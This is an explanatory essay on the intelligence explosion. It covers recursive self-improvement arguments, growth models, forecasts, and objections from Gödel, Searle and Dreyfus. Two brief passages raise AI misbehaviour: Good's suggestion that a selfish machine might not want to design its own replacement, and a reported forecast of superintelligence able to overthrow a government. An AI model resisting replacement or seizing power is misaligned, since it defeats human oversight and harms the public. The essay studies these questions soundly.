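# Objections to the Intelligence Explosion: Limits on Machine Intelligence, Labour-Market Collapse and Resource Constraints

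## What an intelligence explosion is, and what an objection has to show

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Each generation does this work faster than the last, so machines pass far beyond human ability in a short time. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Its supposed end point is superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

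The idea goes back to the 1960s, and for decades people discussed it mostly outside universities. By 2026 it had become a practical matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concluded from preliminary evidence that an explosion is possible. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

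Writers disagree about how fast progress must be to count as an explosion. Chan and colleagues mean that years of advances arrive in months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, keep the term for AI capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so critics have to address the looser sense. Even that sense is more specific than a forecast of rapid economic growth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points to a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy doubles in a matter of months, although no machine is smarter than a person.

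### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic argument in a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
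3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault. Whoever accepts the definition gets the design ability for free, and gets a little more besides: if humans built the machine, and the machine is better than humans at building machines, then it can build something better than itself. (The definition does not guarantee that anyone can build such a machine in the first place, and some critics stop there.)

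Good's "unquestionably" is open to doubt because an explosion requires more than one better machine. The improvement has to repeat, the gains must not shrink from one round to the next, the rounds must not keep getting longer, and someone has to keep supplying the chips and the money. Good's paragraph doesn't argue that any of these conditions would hold. Yudkowsky, who defends the idea, remarks that many people have gone on "to question Good's unquestionable". Cunningham and colleagues make the same point in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short.

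*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012) reports a parody that shows the gap, which came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody believes this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain would presumably stop the series anyway. Machine design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but showing this requires an argument about machine design.

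In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) already predicted that development in science would "unquestionably" be explosive, meaning far faster than in any science before, and guessed 1978 as the date. Good also considered some of the difficulties. The essay bets that machine intelligence has no ceiling, and says the machines themselves would have to suggest remedies for mass unemployment. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

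### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the paragraph into an argument with separate premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then runs:

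1. There will be AI, before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters", a defeater being anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers's case for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine engineers could in principle simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", one that engineers can easily improve. A learning program is probably extendible, but human reproduction is not obviously so, even though it creates human-level intelligence every day.

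The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's, but Chalmers states the assumption that Good left out, the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence still rises with every generation, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Everything in Good's paragraph up to "unquestionably" holds in both cases.

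Chalmers sorts the ways in which the argument could fail into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish as in the halving series.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Some ability may feed on itself, programming for instance, without bringing along the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems.
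- **Manifestation obstacles.** These are the defeaters. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy, money or other resources. Motivational defeaters arise when humans or machines do not want to build the next system, or actively prevent it.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to occur, and that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Against diminishing returns, Chalmers argues that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet that difference was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. The example is weaker than it looks, because the proportionality thesis is about designing designers, and Turing's computer, though a great design, was not a better designer than Turing. Chalmers acknowledges having no knockdown argument for the thesis, but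 calls it the key issue in the 2012 reply and regrets that none of the 26 published commentaries concentrated on it.

Chalmers also concedes that whether gains are "proportionate" depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that scale, such as a logarithmic one. Without an agreed unit, the two sides cannot settle whether gains are proportionate.

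### The growth equation

Economists who model the question mostly begin with computing power, or compute, which does have a unit. Building a model takes training compute, testing research ideas takes experimental compute, and running a finished model takes inference compute. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the old level with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A doubled about every nine months.

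Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If 1 per cent more researchers yield 0.6 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6.

With these two terms the dispute over "unquestionably" fits into one line. Let the speed of progress depend on the efficiency already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^E

Here dA/dt is the amount by which efficiency rises per unit of time, k is a constant, and E is the total elasticity of progress to efficiency. Outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × A^(E−1). Each time A doubles, that rate changes by a factor of 2^(E−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the rest follow:

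| Total elasticity E | Successive doublings, in years | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 … | about 75 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | about 3.3 years |

If E is below one, efficiency keeps rising without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. If E is exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, the growth rate itself rises, and at 1.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years. All three rows look the same in the first year, so telling them apart requires comparing successive doublings or measuring E directly.

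E is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, whether humans or AI are looking. They also produce more capable AI, which helps make further discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues call this second effect the core feedback loop and calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4, that 1 per cent more efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. Then E is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 0.5 rises to 0.9, E is 1.12 and growth accelerates.

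The infinity in the bottom row marks the point where the model must stop being true. Ord expects any real process to bend into an S-curve before then. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For growth to do that, the time taken by each trip round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, must shrink towards zero. If every generation takes three months, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is.

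A second caution is that raising A, the efficiency term, lets the same chips run more artificial researchers but does not by itself make them smarter. Ord therefore calls the process in this equation an efficiency explosion, and regards it as a lower bound because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. A critic could use the same distinction to return to Chalmers's correlation obstacle, arguing that efficiency may rise quickly while ability across the wider economy does not.

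### Fast progress, automated research and an explosion

The equation helps to separate three claims that are easy to run together.

AI can progress fast without any feedback if companies keep adding researchers and chips, as they have done. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. We therefore can't tell from the 700-fold gain in efficiency alone whether E is above or below one. What they call self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up without growth in these outside inputs.

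Research is automated to the extent that AI, rather than people, does the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development which AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Growth could still fade even if that share reached 100 per cent, because each discovery could make the next one sufficiently harder. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a system which gets better at its tasks does not necessarily get better at producing further improvements. Growth can also accelerate before research is fully automated, since E can exceed one while humans still do part of the work.

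An intelligence explosion requires E to stay above one long enough to matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in its definition, which requires the growth rate to keep rising in a sustained proportion as efficiency rises, so a temporary spurt does not count. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both judge that the loop has not yet reached the threshold.

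### Three strengths of objection

The strongest claim a critic can make is that an intelligence explosion cannot start, because machines will never contribute to the design of better machines. This would rule out an explosion permanently, but the critic would have to defend a claim about every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A more modest critic accepts that self-improvement starts but expects it to fade, because E is below one or begins above one and then drops. Cunningham and colleagues show how easily E could drop. If training a model involves two processes that need equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's compute to zero only halves the total. This critic also has to say when the fade begins, because a fade that comes after machines have far surpassed humans doesn't support doubts that they would. Chalmers's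 argument needs only enough rounds of improvement to reach superintelligence, and Ord notes that an S-curve may flatten out many orders of magnitude above its starting point.

The weakest objection is that the feedback loop, though strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, contains a slow step. The delay would give people time to react but would not change where the process ends up. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he is not arguing from analogy. In 1942, each neutron in that reactor produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. Had the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, reached the same ratio alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the slow step may be training runs, which Chan and colleagues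 put at three months or more, or experiments in the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that always picks the best available hypothesis to test. It needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

The five main objections to an intelligence explosion fall at different points on this scale. The objection that machines cannot be intelligent is a reason to think the process cannot start. The objection that general intelligence does not scale up is harder to place, because in some versions machines never get past the human level, while in others they improve for a while in a few narrow skills and then stall. The objection that each improvement is harder to find than the last predicts a fade, and is in effect the claim that E is below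 one.

The two economic objections concern what the equation holds fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI earns money, which buys chips, which produce better AI, so the process might sustain itself through the economy even where research alone would fade. If mass unemployment destroyed customers' incomes, this loop would stop, and investors might also stop paying for the research. Whether the process then faded or was only delayed would depend on whether incomes and investment recovered. The same distinction applies to limits on chips, energy and finance. A shortage that new factories and power stations can relieve within ten years would delay the process by at most ten years, while a limit that no invention can overcome would end it.

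## The case for an intelligence explosion

Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008, and think it plausible that he coined it. Yudkowsky extended Good's argument by pointing out that in earlier kinds of improvement, whatever did the improving stayed roughly fixed. Evolution shaped the human brain, but the brain did not redesign evolution. Scientists have since improved their knowledge and tools enormously, with much the same brains as people had tens of thousands of years ago. When an AI redesigns itself, however, whatever does the improving also gets better.

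Yudkowsky inferred in 2008 that such a process would probably either fizzle out or accelerate sharply, since steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate (E = 1 in the growth equation). The inference is weaker than it looks, because growth also seems steady for a long time when E is merely close to 1. At E = 1.05, a thousandfold rise in efficiency shortens the doubling time by only about 30 per cent.

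Yudkowsky later put the idea in terms of investment. As *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises it, an explosion happens when investing cognitive resources in better cognition speeds up the returns on that investment. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as part of his evidence. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet only humans do science, so the returns to better brains evidently did not collapse over that range. Nobody knows, though, how much of the difference comes from the brain itself and how much from language and accumulated culture.

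### A workforce made of software

More recent proponents picture a workforce of AI researchers rather than a single program rewriting itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The company could copy it, run the copies at faster than human speed, and set them to work on algorithms, training data and code. The result would be a software-only explosion, driven by better methods on a fixed stock of hardware.

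Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, explain why software matters most in the near term. A company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the artificial workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's systems. If an AI has to think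 ten times as long to reach expert level, the workforce shrinks tenfold, though even the low end would still be 200,000.

Chan and colleagues argue that the number and speed of researchers matter by asking what would happen if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Progress would presumably slow dramatically. This is a fair reason to expect some speed-up from a larger workforce, but it doesn't show how much, because wherever extra researchers bring diminishing returns, a tenfold increase speeds up progress by less than a tenfold cut slows it.

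Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, the artificial workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Whether this growth outpaces the rising difficulty of discovery depends on the returns to research, r. This is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1 per cent rise in research effort. If AI does all the research and r is above one, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives an E of about 1.39 in the growth equation, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a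 half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. At that point, what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The software-only argument gets its strength from this calculation, which is fragile. For two of the three areas, the estimate's 90 per cent range extends below one, where progress would fade. The timing also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes nine months, as the GPT-2 example implies, the same arithmetic gives a total of nearly three years. Chan and colleagues also leave out shortages of compute and data, which critics regard as the main obstacle.

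### From narrow skill to broad ability

Millions of artificial researchers would achieve little if they were bad at research or never became good at anything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel addresses both doubts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He writes that earlier that year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

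The main reason for the change was mathematics, where an AI can check whether its answer is right. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either.

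Patel argues that AI research needs these missing abilities even less. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely for the understanding a proof might bring, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that trains better models, even if nobody can explain why it works. Deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. Trying thousands of ideas one after another could therefore be an excellent way to improve AI, even though it is a poor way to do mathematics.

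Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many people already knew that attention, its central mechanism, helped models train in parallel and carry information across long sequences. A persistent enough AI that knew all the neighbouring fields might have combined these ideas. But the example benefits from hindsight. Researchers in 2015 also had plenty of other promising ideas that never combined into anything, and testing each combination takes compute.

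Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student among them argued that nobody can reliably recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, and that models learn what is typical in their data, whereas valuable ideas are exceptions.

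Replying to Patel's essay online, Cindy Wu argued that an AI can only optimise for a measure that somebody has defined, and that defining one it can't cheat on is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist. In pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, researchers measure its errors on text it has not seen. Patel adds tests of general ability: how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how soon a model that has read nothing written after 1700 works out general relativity.

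Some learning methods developed for narrow tasks have turned out to work much more broadly. Researchers designed the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at predicting text in general and at generating images. They developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple coding, and these models are now useful in many other fields. Patel therefore expects the methods that AI researchers find to work widely, even if those researchers are skilled only at improving scores that can be checked.

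AI progress depends on better data as well as better methods, but improving data may not require experts in every subject. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, spent up to about $100,000 on computing to compare collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training than better model design did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which are jobs for AI researchers. The comparison covered only public data and pre-training, so it doesn't show how much later stages of training depend on outside experts.

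Patel's history also lists successes and leaves out the methods that worked on one benchmark and nowhere else. Even the successes transferred unevenly. As Patel points out, GPT-6, OpenAI's 2026 model, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the work of Patel's video editor. Patel replies that GPT-6 still does nearly everything far better than GPT-3, a model from 2020, and that automated research could fit an equal advance into one year. This is the better reply, because it only requires ability to rise on average. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless model narrow and broad capabilities separately. Narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, might accelerate while broad capabilities, meaning skill across the work of the whole economy, improve much more slowly.

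### The economic loop

Better AI brings in more revenue, which can pay for the chips and data needed to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues treat this loop as a possible way around shortages of both, which could otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion.

Their models build on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which links several fields of innovation so that progress in one helps the others, and adds feedback through the economy. Chan and colleagues report that the paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, in the strict sense of reaching infinity, even if some tasks are hard to automate.

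The research and economic loops can accelerate progress together even if neither could alone. Suppose research alone gives E = 0.8, so progress fades. Suppose also that 1 per cent more efficiency earns enough to buy 0.5 per cent more compute, and that 1 per cent more compute speeds up discovery by 0.6 per cent. The economic loop then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which raises the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

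Factories and data centres take years to build, but the calculation assumes that chips arrive as soon as someone pays for them. An explosion that depended on the economic loop would therefore be slower than one driven by software. AI could shorten these delays somewhat. It already helps design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that better robots might automate chip production.

Money is flowing into compute. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading companies are investing a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But this investment does not show that the loop is closed, because much of the money comes from investors who expect future revenue. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show revenue growth to get it.

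### What specialists expect

AI researchers are divided over the argument for an intelligence explosion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. They judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress, and that within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster. Of those who answered, 12 per cent called the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely.

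*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the most recent large survey to repeat the question, conducted in 2023. The median answer was about an even chance, as in 2016 and 2022, despite how much AI had improved since 2016. The survey also asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point, and a 10 per cent chance that AI would by then be vastly better than humans. For 30 years, the figures were 80 and 60 per cent. All these answers predate the systems that now do much of the work in AI laboratories.

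More recently, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, most often citing a shortage of compute. We shouldn't read these numbers as a poll, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through papers on self-improvement and others through personal recommendation.

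The interviews are more useful for explaining the disagreement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another fail. One academic said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being ridiculed as a crackpot. Each side has a reason to distrust the other's judgement, since the companies attract believers and profit from excitement, while universities reward criticism.

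Individual forecasts became much bolder in 2026. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had come to the "reluctant view" that AI will do AI research from end to end (Clark, 2026). In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported the odds that two researchers gave for an explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put them above 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil said about 20 per cent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, unless companies slow down, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

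These forecasts are not independent. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their dates in response to a single report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. These revisions add little to the evidence in the report itself.

The record of those who predicted rapid AI progress deserves some weight. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025. By contrast, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up well. Williams, who remains a sceptic, concludes that critics have often underestimated AI. However, correctly predicting AI's abilities does not establish that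 its progress will feed on itself.

### What proponents concede

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one, because computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They add that economists have tested the growth equation in fields that grow by a few per cent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what millions of artificial researchers would do. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are. Tasks that resist automation and processes that take time could also slow progress, but Chan and colleagues say we lack the evidence to judge how much either would matter.

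Some proponents of the intelligence explosion accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it surpasses humans in general. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much at first, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI ability could therefore increase very rapidly without an equally sudden change in the rest of the world.

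Patel grants that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything. He had argued for a year and a half that they are less productive because they are weak at learning on the job. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that others now treat it as the default expectation. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date substantially, so he advises against any plan that works only if the decisive events happen in 2027.

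## The view that machines cannot be intelligent

All these forecasts assume that a machine can do original research. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued against versions of this assumption long before any machine was good enough to test it on. Their four best-known arguments start from mathematical logic, the meaning of words, bodily skill and the theory of computation.

Most of these writers argue that a machine cannot be a mind, or cannot do everything a mind does. An intelligence explosion requires only machines that keep getting better at designing machines. So it matters both whether each argument is sound and whether it would rule out an explosion if it were.

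### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to handle simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system S, a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved G, then G would be false and S would have contradicted itself, which a consistent system never does. So S cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

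The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine follows definite rules from a definite starting point, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement that the machine cannot produce as true.
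3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do.

The obvious response is to add the missing statement to the machine's axioms. Lucas replies that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel statement. He argues that even a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements indefinitely must generate them by some finite rule, and a person can use that rule to construct another. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a particular machine, and he then finds something it cannot do.

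The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument works, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

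The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that conditional statement too. But S cannot prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed in a second theorem, so to do better than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But here S is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician could ever establish, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that such an enormous system contains no contradiction. If S describes the person's own mind, the person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and people have no better proof of that than machines have.

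Lucas anticipated the objection, and credits forms of it to the logicians Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam. Putnam suggested that humans might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answers that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them. Unlike an inconsistent system, which can prove any statement, people don't assert just anything. He adds that we may properly affirm our own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it to think at all.

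This doesn't rescue step 3. The fact that people correct their mistakes shows that they are mostly reliable, not that they are consistent. Assuming consistency is also different from knowing it, and a machine could make the same assumption on the same informal grounds. Lucas would object that a machine's informal reasoning also follows rules, so Gödel's method applies to those rules too. But it applies only if everything the machine would ever accept by those rules is consistent, and again nobody knows whether it is.

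The philosopher C. H. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in a short reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He asked Lucas to consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a different kind of mind from Lucas.

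Even if the argument were sound, an intelligence explosion would still be possible. Lucas allows that a machine may do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and calls the question that defeats it "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". A machine would not need to prove its own Gödel statement to design a better AI system. Lucas even grants that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then stop calling it a machine. If such systems designed better ones, the result would still be an intelligence explosion, even if they were no longer called machines.

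### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle objected to a different claim, which he called strong AI, that a computer understands simply by running the right program. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching some of the characters with others. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers so good that readers outside take them for the work of a native speaker. Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that understanding cannot consist in running a program, and argues that any mechanism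 that does produce understanding must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.

Searle took the example from programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. Nobody builds AI that way now, but this does little to weaken the argument, because Searle applied it to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A modern language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by engineers as rules. A person with enough paper and time could still do the multiplications by hand, and would understand the conversation no better than Searle understands Chinese.

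Many critics give the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of the room and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and files. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters mean. Defenders of the systems reply say that the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man running it does not. Philosophers have debated this for over 40 years without agreeing.

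The possibility of an intelligence explosion does not depend on who is right, though. Suppose the notes passed into the room contain the code that trains an AI model, the results of the last fifty experiments and a request, in Chinese, for a change worth trying. In Searle's story the room's answers are as good as a competent Chinese speaker's, so suppose that here they are as good as those of a competent AI engineer who speaks Chinese. Someone outside runs the suggested code and passes the results back in, and the man follows his rules to write the next suggestion. After enough rounds, the notes coming out of the room describe a better rulebook. The man replaces his old rulebook with this one, and the room's next suggestions are better than its last. This is recursive self-improvement, and the man never needs to understand what the notes mean.

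Searle's argument does not support the claim that no rulebook could produce such good answers without understanding. He assumes that the room gives excellent answers in order to show that excellent answers are not enough for understanding. A critic could still make the claim, and it may have been reasonable in 1980, but it concerns what machines can do, which experience can test.

### Skill, bodies and complex systems

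Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that there were limits to what machines could do, first in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and then more fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time were trying to write human knowledge down as facts and rules. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that most human know-how does not take that form. A good driver does not consult rules about braking distances, and a chess master sees at once which few moves are worth considering.

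Dreyfus thought the central difficulty was working out which facts are relevant. Suppose a program contains a million facts about everyday life. If somebody says that it's starting to rain, the program has to work out that the open window matters and the colour of the curtains doesn't. Programmers can add a rule about which facts matter when it rains, but the program then needs another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. In Dreyfus's view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, and have grown up in a world where some things already stand out as important. Common sense, on this view, rests on a background that nobody could write down.

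Dreyfus was largely right about the systems he was describing, since decades of work on hand-written rules never produced general common sense. He was less accurate on details such as the ability of chess programs, which he scorned before losing a game to one in 1967.

The argument applies poorly to trained networks, since nobody writes the rules that a network follows. In the introduction to a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks learn from examples without needing explicit rules, and made a narrower objection. Any set of examples fits many different generalisations, and he thought a network would probably have to share human needs and have something like a human body to generalise as people do.

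Language models are the best reply to this objection. They have no bodies, yet they learned a great deal of everyday common sense from text, including the kind of facts about rain and windows that researchers had struggled to write down as rules. They also make mistakes no person would make, so Dreyfus may have been right that machines generalise differently from people. But a machine doesn't have to generalise as people do to improve AI. Much of AI research consists of reading papers, writing code and running experiments on computers, and lacking a body is little handicap for that work. Dreyfus's argument would now be a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion if it were applied to physical work in factories and laboratories.

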